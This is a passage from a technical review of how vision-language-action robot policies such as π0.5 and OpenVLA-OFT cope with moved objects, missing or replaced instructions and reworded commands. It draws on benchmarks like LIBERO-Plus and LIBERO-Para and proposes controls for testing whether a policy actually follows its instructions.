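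A second test of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO gave different figures. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, measured success rates of 29%, 53%, 19% and 6% with moved objects, in the order of the table, while three other VLAs scored between 0% and 13.5%. π0.5 was therefore weak on moved objects in both tests, but on changed tasks they measured 17%, 55%, 10% and 17%, where Zhou and colleagues had measured almost no success. A different version of the model or the benchmark could explain the differences.

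### Reaching for something that is not there

Zhou and colleagues moved the objects by increasing distances to see how performance fell. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 had some successes up to 0.4 units and none beyond that. Simulators of this kind normally measure in metres, which would make these distances 20 and 40 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance to a stronger architecture and broader training data, but they did not test the effect of each separately.

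To see what the arm was doing when it failed, Zhou and colleagues changed a task in which it had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. The arm followed nearly the same path whether they moved the bottle, replaced it with an unrelated object or removed it. It tried to pick up a tin of alphabet soup that stood in the bottle's place, and it still made the fetching motion when nothing was there. It also repeated the motion when the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx".

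This changes what some of the good scores mean. Rewording the instructions barely lowered any model's average (the largest fall was from 0.98 to 0.90), and new colours and textures lowered scores only slightly in most suites. An arm that replays a fixed motion would score well on both tests, since neither change alters the motion it needs. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The effects of new backgrounds varied more. π0.5 fell to between 0.46 and 0.73, and π0 to between 0.27 and 0.60, while OpenVLA scored at least 0.85 on three suites and 0.00 on the object suite.

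Replay also fails when a task combines two familiar motions. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on when given each instruction separately. When asked to do one and then the other, it consistently failed and produced movements that resembled its training recordings.

### Why random placement helps only inside the range

The obvious way to stop a policy memorising an object's position is to draw a new position for every training episode, as Liu and colleagues did with their rectangle on the table. The benefit is easiest to gauge with a deliberately crude policy that stores every demonstration, finds the one in which the block was nearest to its current position, and replays that motion unchanged.

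Suppose the gripper can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres and the training positions are spread at random over a square of 20 by 20 centimetres. Ignoring the edges of the square, the chance that any one demonstration is close enough to a new position inside it is

q = π · 2² / 20² ≈ 0.031

and the chance that at least one of N demonstrations is close enough is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If the plate also moves at random, in a square of its own, a useful demonstration must match both positions, so q² replaces q. The policy's success rates are then:

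| Demonstrations | Only the block moves | Block and plate both move | Block 15 cm outside its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 96% | 9% | 0% |
| 400 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 100% | 96% | 0% |

Given a hundred demonstrations, a policy that can only copy them scores 96% on new positions. A high score on new positions within the training range is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything general about reaching. Adding demonstrations from inside that range does not change performance outside it.

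A trained network can do better than this by blending neighbouring motions, so it needs fewer demonstrations within the range of demonstrated placements. Outside that range, there are demonstrations on only one side, and the network has to extrapolate from them without training data to correct its errors.

In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) mapped such a boundary for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The policy took no instruction, learned from scripted demonstrations and observed the scene as a 3D point cloud. They tested it with the button at 441 positions on a 30 by 40 centimetre grid. Nine demonstrations at spread-out positions gave a working area much larger than nine times the area from one, so the network was interpolating. Adding many more demonstrations near the centre left the outline of the working area almost unchanged. A smaller button, which requires a more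 exact press, shrank the area. The crude policy behaves the same way, since halving the tolerance in the formula divides q by four.

### How success grows with the number of layouts

Xue and colleagues also measured the effect of more demonstrations on a harder simulated task, inserting a peg into a socket with a tolerance of 1 centimetre. Both objects could be placed anywhere in areas of 40 by 20 centimetres, and the test covered 2,025 combinations of positions. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 150 raised the best policy's performance by 37%, but increasing it from 150 to 200 raised performance by only 6%. Image encoders pretrained on web data helped the policies that used ordinary camera images, but those policies still needed demonstrations that covered the workspace.

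The crude policy would succeed in about 0.2% of these layouts after 150 demonstrations, so the trained network must have done far more than replay whole recordings. It may have learned to approach the peg and the socket as partly separate skills.

Results on real robots also show that policies succeed less often when more things move. *MOVE* (2025) reports success rates for policies trained on 20,000 timesteps of demonstrations and tested over the same range of positions as in training. The success rate was 67.5% when only the object's position varied, 44.7% when the target location varied too, and 31.7% when the camera also moved. Because the amount of training data stayed the same, each added source of variation left the possible combinations more thinly covered.

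If coverage matters most, some of the demonstrations can be synthetic. DemoGen (Xue et al.) splits one human demonstration into segments where the hand touches an object and segments where it moves freely. For each new object position, it shifts the contact segments with the object, plans new free movements to connect them, and edits the point cloud to match. Each new demonstration takes about 0.01 seconds to compute. Policies trained on these demonstrations averaged 74.6% success over eight real-world tasks, with objects placed across the reachable area of the table.

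For a VLA, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* gives success rates at three sizes of displacement. The researchers adapted π0.5 to three long LIBERO tasks with one demonstration, with one demonstration followed by reinforcement learning, or with 50 human demonstrations. They then moved the target objects by a random amount up to a limit. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
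|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 10.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 35.6 | 14.2 |
| 50 demonstrations | 79.3 | 63.3 | 24.7 |

Success falls more steeply with distance than these figures show. The researchers drew each new position evenly from a disc, so a quarter of the positions in the "up to 20 cm" test were within 10 cm of the original. In one task only a single bowl moved, so the success rate for each ring of the disc can be calculated. The policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 88.7%, 70.0% and 37.3% at the three limits, which implies about 64% success when the bowl moved between 5 and 10 cm, and about 26% between 10 and 20 cm. The bowl also turned by a slightly larger angle at each limit, so distance may not explain all of the fall.

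The advantage of 50 demonstrations could come from their number or their variety. To find out, the researchers collected 50 successful episodes from the policy trained with reinforcement learning and trained the original model to imitate them. The resulting model handled moved objects worse than the policy that had produced the episodes, and much worse than the model trained on 50 human demonstrations. The human demonstrations covered a broader range of situations, which suggests that variety mattered more than number. The comparison can't rule out that people also moved the arm in ways that transfer better.

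Widening the range of starting positions during reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence. On two of the tasks, the researchers let the agent practise with objects up to 5 centimetres from their usual places, then up to 10, then up to 20, moving on each time success passed 60%. Average success rose from 51.0% to 69.3% in the 5-centimetre test and from 18.3% to 52.0% in the 10-centimetre test, without any new demonstrations. Using fifty demonstrations still gave higher success rates, at 89.3% and 72.3%.

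Variety in the rest of the scene has a similar effect. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, fine-tuned π0 with a variant of PPO on pick-and-place tasks in generated scenes. The scenes differed in their objects and backgrounds, while object positions varied at random throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of diverse surroundings and not of diverse positions. Success rates are percentages, averaged over three runs:

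| Training scenes | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On training scenes | 94.3 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| On unseen scenes | 53.2 | 61.3 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 77.9 |

As in CoinRun, the agent with the best training score does worst in unfamiliar surroundings. The curve flattens after about 25 scenes, but all the agents used the same amount of computing, so an agent with 50 scenes practised half as much in each as an agent with 25. Choi and colleagues therefore leave open whether more scenes would help if the agents had more computing.

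*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four policies learning one pick-and-place task on a cheap real arm. With a few dozen demonstrations, a pretrained VLA was far ahead. With a hundred or more, a small network trained from scratch did at least as well. The plateaus in these results raise a similar doubt, because they may reflect a true ceiling or only the fixed length of training. For this task, at least, pretraining mostly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

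### Is a large displacement a test of understanding?

One could object that moving an object 20 centimetres mainly tests motor skill. An agent might recognise the red block in its new place and still fail because it has never practised the reach. If so, the zero scores on LIBERO-PRO would be weak evidence about whether the agents understand their tasks.

There is good evidence that motor failures are common. In 240 real-robot trials, Choi and colleagues recorded execution errors, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, separately from interpretation errors, such as going to the wrong object. The version of π0 trained only on demonstrations made execution errors in 66.7% of its trials and interpretation errors in 18.3%. After reinforcement learning in simulation, execution errors fell to 18.3% and interpretation errors to 6.7%, while overall success rose from 21.7% to 75%. These trials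 did not isolate the effect of moving an object, but they show that a robot can fail often even when it usually aims for the right object.

The objection doesn't fit the failures that Zhou and colleagues filmed, though. An arm that saw the bottle in its new place but lacked the skill to reach it should at least start moving in a different direction. The arm on LIBERO-PRO followed nearly its old path, and did so again when there was no bottle. Practice at longer reaches would correct this only if it also made the agent's movements depend on where the object is.

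Swapping two objects is a further check because both positions held an object during training. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, the π0.5 policy trained with one demonstration and reinforcement learning averaged 88.7% on five tasks with the objects in their usual places, and 0% after a swap. Unfamiliar distances alone are unlikely to explain the drop, but limited motor skill may have contributed, because a swap can require a new direction of approach or a different order of grasps.

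*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* comes closest to separating the two explanations, because it scored grasping any object separately from picking the named one. When the objects could be anywhere, the models could no longer find the right one by going to a familiar region, but even 100,000 demonstrations did not teach SmolVLA or π0.5 to follow the instruction reliably. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 brought SmolVLA no meaningful improvement on any measure. π0.5 improved slightly at reaching, grasping and picking the right object, but its success rate remained low.

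## Agents that succeed while ignoring the instruction

A language-blind policy takes the same actions whatever the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", for example, the arm still went through its usual motion. Ordinary training can produce language-blind policies, which can still earn near-perfect scores on a standard benchmark.

### When the scene gives away the task

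Suppose the training data has two scenes. One has a red block, a blue block and a plate, and the instruction is always "put the red block on the plate". The other has a mug, a spoon and a tray, and the instruction is always "put the mug on the tray". Because each scene has only one instruction, the image alone is enough to predict the right movement, and learning from demonstrations doesn't require the agent to use the instruction. Neither does training from reward, because a policy that ignores the instruction would still get the full reward every time.

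Information theory limits how much the words can help. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the agent has seen the scene. H(a | o) is the remaining uncertainty about the demonstrator's action, and it is also the lowest average training loss, −log π, that a blind policy can reach. With the instruction as a further input, the lowest loss is H(a | o, l). The difference between the two losses is the most that reading can gain:

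I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o)

With one instruction per scene, H(l | o) is zero and so is the gain. If the instruction specified the blue block in 1% of the first scene's episodes, H(l | o) would be about 0.08 bits there, compared with 1 bit for an equal split. Even an equal split only weakly encourages the agent to use the instruction, because once the arm has visibly set off towards one of the blocks, the image predicts most of the remaining movement.

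*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both derive this limit. It shows that a policy gains almost nothing in training by reading the instruction, but a policy that does read it fits the data equally well. *APT* argues that training favours the policy that ignores the instruction because that policy is simpler. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the limit.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far a robot model can get without words. They trained one on demonstrations with the instructions hidden and compared it with a version that received them. The scores are success rates in per cent:

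| Benchmark | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO, Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO, Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO, Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene is used for only one task, so the scene alone is enough to determine the task. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy that isn't given the instruction can only pick one at random, and its 9.8% success rate is about the one in ten expected from random choice.

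### What a blind policy scores on each test

Three hypothetical policies act in the scene with the two blocks, and each completes 95% of the movements it attempts. The first is blind and repeats a fixed path. The second finds the red block by sight, wherever it is, and puts it on the plate. The third understands the instruction and follows it.

| Test | Blind, fixed path | Blind, finds the red block | Follows the instruction |
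|---|---|---|---|
| Usual request, usual layout | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| "Set the crimson cube on the dish" | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Usual request, red block moved | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| "Put the blue block on the plate" | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The policy that always finds the red block passes the rewording test and the layout test without having learned what any word means. It fails only when asked for something else in the same scene, so its instruction gap is zero if the new instructions are rewordings and 95 points if they ask for the blue block.

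A test that mixes requests can hide the fact that an agent ignores its instructions. Suppose a policy always reaches for the red block and picks it up 95% of the time. If 80% of the test instructions are for the red block and 20% are for the blue one, the policy scores 0.8 × 95% = 76%, which could be mistaken for an imperfect understanding of language. If each scene has *k* equally common requests, the policy scores 95% divided by *k*.

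### Ten models on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both rewording and layout changes on a large scale. It varied LIBERO tasks in seven ways: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, and noise in the image. A language model reworded the instructions without changing the goal. It added irrelevant chat, replaced names with descriptions (a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food"), or changed how much reasoning the sentence required.

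Of the ten models, nine had learned from demonstrations, some of them with web or video data as well. RIPT-VLA added reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once. Success rates are in per cent, with the loss in points in brackets:

| Model | Original | Reworded instruction | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 (−49.7) | 31.6 (−44.9) |
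| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 (−15.6) | 77.1 (−20.0) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 73.2 (−22.1) | 72.3 (−23.0) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 83.6 (−14.0) | 73.2 (−24.4) |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 (−33.2) | 70.4 (−23.8) |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 63.3 (−22.2) | 70.3 (−15.2) |
| Nora | 87.9 | 67.0 (−20.9) | 63.9 (−24.0) |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 44.2 (−34.9) | 39.4 (−39.7) |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 (−23.4) | 34.3 (−60.9) |
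| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 (−17.4) | 76.5 (−21.0) |

Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop after new backgrounds (23.1). Layout changes lowered them by 29.7 points, and a new camera viewpoint or starting pose by about 60. The difference between rewording and layout comes almost entirely from UniVLA; without it, the average drops are 25.6 points for rewording and 26.2 for layout. The size of a rewording and the size of a displacement also have no common unit, so these results cannot establish whether agents are worse in general at handling new wording or new layouts.

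In the layout column, some episodes add unfamiliar objects to the scene and others move or turn the target. Fei and colleagues also scored these two changes separately. Extra objects lowered the scores of π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA only slightly, while displaced targets lowered them greatly. Fei and colleagues took the small effect of extra objects as a sign that these models attend to the target, but a model repeating a memorised motion would also be unaffected by objects outside its path. The results with displaced targets are therefore more informative.

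The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 tasks, after Fei and colleagues removed those that all or most of their models solved. The models' scores on each suite fit the shortcut explanation. On reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 53.2% in the Goal suite, where models need the instruction, and between 80.5% and 99.0% in the other three. π0 scored 39.3% on Goal and between 58.8% and 70.0% elsewhere. Seven of the ten models did worst on Goal. Part of the reason may be that Goal is harder, since changed layouts also hurt OpenVLA-OFT most there.

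More varied training data brought modest gains. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned the all-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied wording, lighting, backgrounds, viewpoints, image noise and added objects. The model's score rose from 81.0% to 85.8% on reworded instructions and from 68.7% to 77.6% on changed layouts, although none of the new demonstrations had a displaced target. It still scored only 55.1% on reworded instructions in the Goal suite.

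### When two changes coincide

Fei and colleagues also measured how pairs of changes interact. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They imagine running all four conditions equally often and keeping only the successful episodes. Their measure, Δ, is the covariance between the two changes among those successes, which simplifies to

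Δ = (s₀₀ · s₁₁ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

Δ is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀, meaning that each change removes the same fraction of successes with or without the other. The interaction defined earlier for the four-way table is zero when the loss from both changes equals the sum of their separate losses, so the two measures can disagree. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.75% of 2,000 episodes with a changed layout, 57.30% with a new viewpoint and 35.95% with both. If s₀₀ is its original success rate of 97.1%, the multiplicative rule predicts 42.3% success with both changes and the additive rule predicts 32.0%. The actual rate lies between these predictions, so Δ is negative (about −0.009) while the additive interaction is +4.0 points.

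Fei and colleagues tried fifteen pairs with OpenVLA-OFT. Δ was negative for all of them, and twelve were statistically significant in a chi-squared test. They left out rewording because they suspected its scores were "deceptive", so LIBERO-Plus does not measure how a new layout and a new instruction combine.

### Removing the instruction

Fei and colleagues based their suspicion on two further experiments. In the blank-instruction test, they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty string instead of a sentence. Its success in the Object suite hardly changed. Success dropped seriously only on long tasks, which they attributed to a greater need for guidance. By contrast, when they blacked out every camera image, success fell to almost zero.

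Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, repeated the blank test with three models fine-tuned on demonstrations and obtained a different pattern. Each cell shows success in per cent with the instruction, then without it:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
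| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 95.8 → 3.4 |

Performance on long tasks fell in all three models, but OpenVLA-OFT lost only 9.5 points on them, compared with 87.9 on Goal. This agrees with the results of the images-only model that Lian and colleagues trained. The number of tasks per scene is therefore a better explanation than task length for when the instruction matters, though it does not account for Fei and colleagues' own result on long tasks.

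π0 lost most of its success in every suite, which might suggest that it follows instructions closely. The results when the instruction names a different object rule this out.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

In their replaced-goal test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object in it, and changed the success condition to match. The success rate dropped nearly to zero. Recordings show the arm still carrying out the old task. When told to put the butter in the basket, it picked up the alphabet soup.

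Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark around such requests and counted how often a model did the new task and how often it did the old one. Averaged over four suites, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of episodes and the old one in 78.6%. The corresponding figures were 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5, and 9.6% and 45.0% for π0. In the Object version, π0 touched the named object in only 6.0% of episodes and never completed the new task. π0's collapse on a blank instruction was therefore not evidence of understanding, because an empty string is an unusual input that can disrupt a policy that has never learned what the words refer to.

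Newer models show the same mixture. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions. These are their success rates in LIBERO's Object suite, in per cent:

| Model | Usual instruction | Random sentence | Other object named: new task | Other object named: old task |
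|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 49.2 | 1.3 | 84.4 |

Given an instruction for a new task on real robots, π0.5 completed it in 5.8% of trials and completed the old task in 74.2%. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 3.3% of trials and the old one in 90.8%. The named objects were all visible, within reach and present in the training set. An unrelated sentence disrupted the old task more than a clear request for a different task did.

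These models' actions do change with the words, so the models are not strictly language-blind. Jiang and colleagues could also use simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the models' internal signals with high accuracy. However, this information rarely determines which object the arm picks up.

### Evidence that some models do use the words

The 2025 abstract of *LIBERO-Plus* states that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely", but the paper's own results don't support so strong a claim. OpenVLA, WorldVLA and π0 lost between 33 and 50 points when instructions were reworded, while a policy that ignored instructions completely would have lost none. Fei and colleagues left the quoted sentence out of the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

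The object from the training task also seems to interfere with following a new instruction, at least in some models. Fang and colleagues tested one set of new instructions twice, once in the full scene and once without that object. Averaged over three models, removing it raised the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the named object from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Some improvement would occur by chance, because fewer wrong objects remain, but the touch rate rose from 6.8% to 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and reached 92.7% for π0.

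Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more direct counterexample in *InstructMove*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from scenes with several objects that the arm could pick up, so the image did not reveal the target. They then tested the model on 100 six-object scenes with new examples of familiar kinds of object. The arm reached the requested object in 74% of episodes. When they named a different object in the same scenes, the arm reached that one in 72%, far above the 17% expected from choosing at random.

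The entropy argument predicts this result, since H(l | o) was large in the training data. But π0 learned from the same data and reached the named object in only 32% of episodes with new examples, so the pretrained model or its design must matter as well as the variety of scenes.

*HandsOn* (2026) found a similarly wide range among four models that control a robot hand. The task was to place one of two balls in a bowl. For 1,000 recorded images, the researchers compared where each model would send the palm one second later when the instruction named the correct ball and when it named the other. The models' outputs are partly random, so the researchers also ran the correct instruction twice. Changing the name moved DM0.5's predicted position by 17.0 centimetres, compared with 8.2 between the two identical runs. For HY-Embodied, the figures were 7.3 and 8.8, so the name had no visible effect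 beyond the model's ordinary variation.

### An instruction can select a place

A policy can respond to a new request without looking for the requested object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed for six VLAs trained on demonstrations. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location of the scene's usual task. Zhang and colleagues call this the scene shortcut.

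π0, π0-fast and usually π0.5 did something different. They went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene, even though it now stood elsewhere. In this "instruction shortcut", the words choose a remembered location, and the arm goes there regardless of what the camera shows. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the usual target with another object and left the instruction alone, π0.5 reached the target in 42 of 200 episodes, and the other five models almost always closed the gripper at its old place.

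Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials. This apparently conflicting finding can be compatible with the previous result if the original target was standing where the newly requested object used to be. An arm that goes to that spot appears to ignore the instruction if researchers record only which object it picks up.

### Controls for a sound test

A test of instruction following needs scenes that allow more than one task. In Zhao and colleagues' formal statement of this condition, at least two goals must be plausible and physically possible in a scene, and exactly one of them must match the instruction. The goals should also be about equally common in the test, or a policy that ignores the instruction can score well by always choosing the most common one.

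The cleanest comparison changes only the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes RoboTwin-IF, a benchmark for a two-armed robot in which episodes come in pairs. Both episodes in a pair start from the same pixels, object positions and arm pose, but their instructions differ in one element of meaning, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the instructions. *CogACT2* (2026) extends the idea to sets of more than two instructions. In one of its tasks, the robot stacks three coloured blocks in whichever of the six possible orders the instruction specifies, so a policy that always built the same stack would succeed one time in six.

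Scores should measure how often a policy follows both instructions in a pair, as well as how often it succeeds in single episodes. With two possible targets, a policy that picks one at random is right in half of all episodes but follows both instructions only a quarter of the time, and a policy that always picks the same target never follows both. With *k* targets, a random choice matches all *k* instructions with probability (1/k)ᵏ, which is 3.7% for three targets and 0.4% for four. *ManipScope* (2026) lists this chance level for each of its scenes.

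Testing an agent with a blank instruction measures how much of its score it could have earned without language. High success is clear evidence that the test does not require language, but a low score is ambiguous, as it was for π0. Lian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training a separate model without instructions, so the blank input matched its training. Blank runs can also reveal behaviour that success rates don't capture. When Zhao and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction, it reached for some object in all 100 scenes and lifted one in 64. It did almost the same when they named an object that was not in the scene.

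A swapped instruction should name an object the agent has already learned to handle, since otherwise a failure may reflect a missing skill. Researchers should record which object the arm approaches separately from whether it completes the task. They also need to repeat runs with the unchanged instruction, because a partly random policy will vary its behaviour even when the words stay the same. The named object should be moved from its training position and a different object put in its place. An agent that has learned only where to go for each name will then pick up the wrong object.

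## Familiar requests in new words

An agent that uses its instruction may still depend on the exact wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), Watts and Cui found that π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations, turned on a simulated stove in 100% of episodes when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate", though the two instructions can mean the same thing.

### From tokens to movement

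The two sentences already differ at the first step of processing, because "stove" and "hot plate" become different tokens. In another task, Watts and Cui raised the success rate by 44 percentage points just by changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi".

Pretraining gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, but not identical ones. Let z be the vectors for a training sentence and z + δ the vectors for a rewording of it. If δ is small, the predicted movement changes by about

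Δa ≈ J · δ

where J describes how strongly the movement responds to each direction of change in z. In a policy that tolerates rewording, J · δ is close to zero whenever δ leaves the meaning alone.

Fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences does nothing to ensure that a policy responds the same way to paraphrases. A model fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite sees only ten sentences, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Training favours a strong response to whatever distinguishes those ten sentences but doesn't constrain the response to other differences. The policy can therefore react strongly to changes in wording that don't change the meaning.

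The original OpenVLA, which learned from demonstrations, shows the effect in its training loss. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.0002 with the training sentences and 2.68 with rewordings. Since the loss is −log of a probability, the typical probability of the demonstrated action fell from over 99.9% to about 7%. They then trained the model further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten original sentences with 210 rewordings. Rewording an instruction had lowered the model's success rate by 38.0 points before this training but had no measurable effect afterwards. With reworded instructions, the success rate of a control model given the same extra training on the original sentences still fell by 32.0 points, so the narrow range of sentences caused most of the drop.

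A model can preserve the meaning of a reworded instruction internally and still produce the wrong movement. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied VLA-Adapter, a small VLA that had learned ten tasks from demonstrations in one shared scene. They compared the movement it predicted for a reworded instruction with those it predicted for the ten training sentences. The closest match was the correct task in 67.5% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. For π0.5, it was the correct task in 94.1% of cases.

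They then used eight of the tasks to find 32 directions in the language model's output that separated rewordings from training sentences. Removing those directions for the other two tasks raised success from 55% to 90% over 20 episodes. Because the directions came from different tasks, removing them could not have supplied the right answer, so the information must already have been in the output, along with a shift that caused the action network to make errors. The test was small, but removing these directions also roughly halved the difference between the predicted movements and the right ones, while removing 32 random directions did not reduce it.

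### Word order, verbs, object names and politeness

Li and colleagues also compared kinds of rewording on LIBERO's Spatial suite. A language model wrote the new sentences, with orders to keep every object and spatial relation. The original OpenVLA then attempted 250 episodes with each kind:

| Instruction | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Training sentence | 85.6 |
| Synonyms for verbs and minor nouns | 70.8 |
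| Conversational or polite phrasing | 57.6 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | 56.8 |
| Sentence structure rebuilt | 37.6 |

Restructuring the sentence lowered the score the most, probably because the tasks in this suite differ only in which of two black bowls the robot must move. One training sentence begins "pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin", and its restructured version begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl", which puts the words that identify the bowl where the verb was. Some of the polite versions also changed the word order, so their score does not show the effect of politeness alone.

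*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner separation. It takes the ten tasks of the Goal suite, which share a scene, and crosses four ways of naming the object with eleven ways of expressing the action. Excluding the original wording, this gives 43 types of rewording, with about a hundred examples of each. "Turn on the cooktop" changes the object's name, "Fire up the stove" changes the verb, "Go to the stove and turn it on" changes the structure, and "Could you turn on the stove?" adds politeness.

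New object names reduced success the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of episodes when the reworded instruction kept the object's name and in 41.7% when it used a different name. Across seven models, this difference ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar verbs matter less than unfamiliar nouns because a robot at a table has few actions to choose from, and often only one that suits a given object.

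Success also declined as requests became less direct, from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints. Some of these failures are understandable, since a person could answer "Is the stove heating up?" without touching the stove, and "The stove is still off" contains no explicit request.

To give harder rewordings more weight, Kim and colleagues define a paraphrase distance for each one:

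PD = 1 − ½ (S_K + S_T)

S_K measures how closely the content words match the original in meaning, and S_T how closely the grammatical structure matches. Their PRIDE score is the share of the total distance that belongs to successful episodes:

PRIDE = 100 · Σ yᵢ PDᵢ / Σ PDᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A model that handles a rewording with PD = 0.1 and fails one with PD = 0.4 has a success rate of 50% but a PRIDE of only 20. All seven models had learned from demonstrations:

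| Model | Training sentences (%) | Rewordings (%) | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal suite only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| π0.5, only the action part tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 32.0 |

Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks did not help it follow reworded instructions, presumably because each task still came with a single sentence. The fully fine-tuned π0.5 kept 73% of its success under rewording. A version whose language part was left untouched during fine-tuning kept only half, though it might be expected to retain more of its pretrained vocabulary.

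In most failures, the arm took the wrong path rather than fumbling the grasp. Kim and colleagues averaged the arm's path over successful episodes and measured how far each failed path strayed from that average, after aligning the two in time. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures strayed further than any success had. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models misidentified the task. The measure cannot prove misidentification in each case, since an arm that wandered aimlessly would also stray far, but it does rule out a near miss on the right path.

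Standard scores reveal little about how well models handle reworded instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six released models and found that average success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks differed by only 1.58 points between the best and the worst, while the spread on LIBERO-Para was 31.08 points.

### One edit at a time

A paraphrase often changes several words, which makes it hard to tell which one lowered the success rate. Watts and Cui therefore looked for "single-edit swings", pairs of sentences that ask for the same thing and differ by one edit, but differ significantly in success. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0 on SIMPLER, a set of simulated replicas of real robot experiments. Both models had learned from demonstrations, and π0's fine-tuning had included several phrasings of each task.

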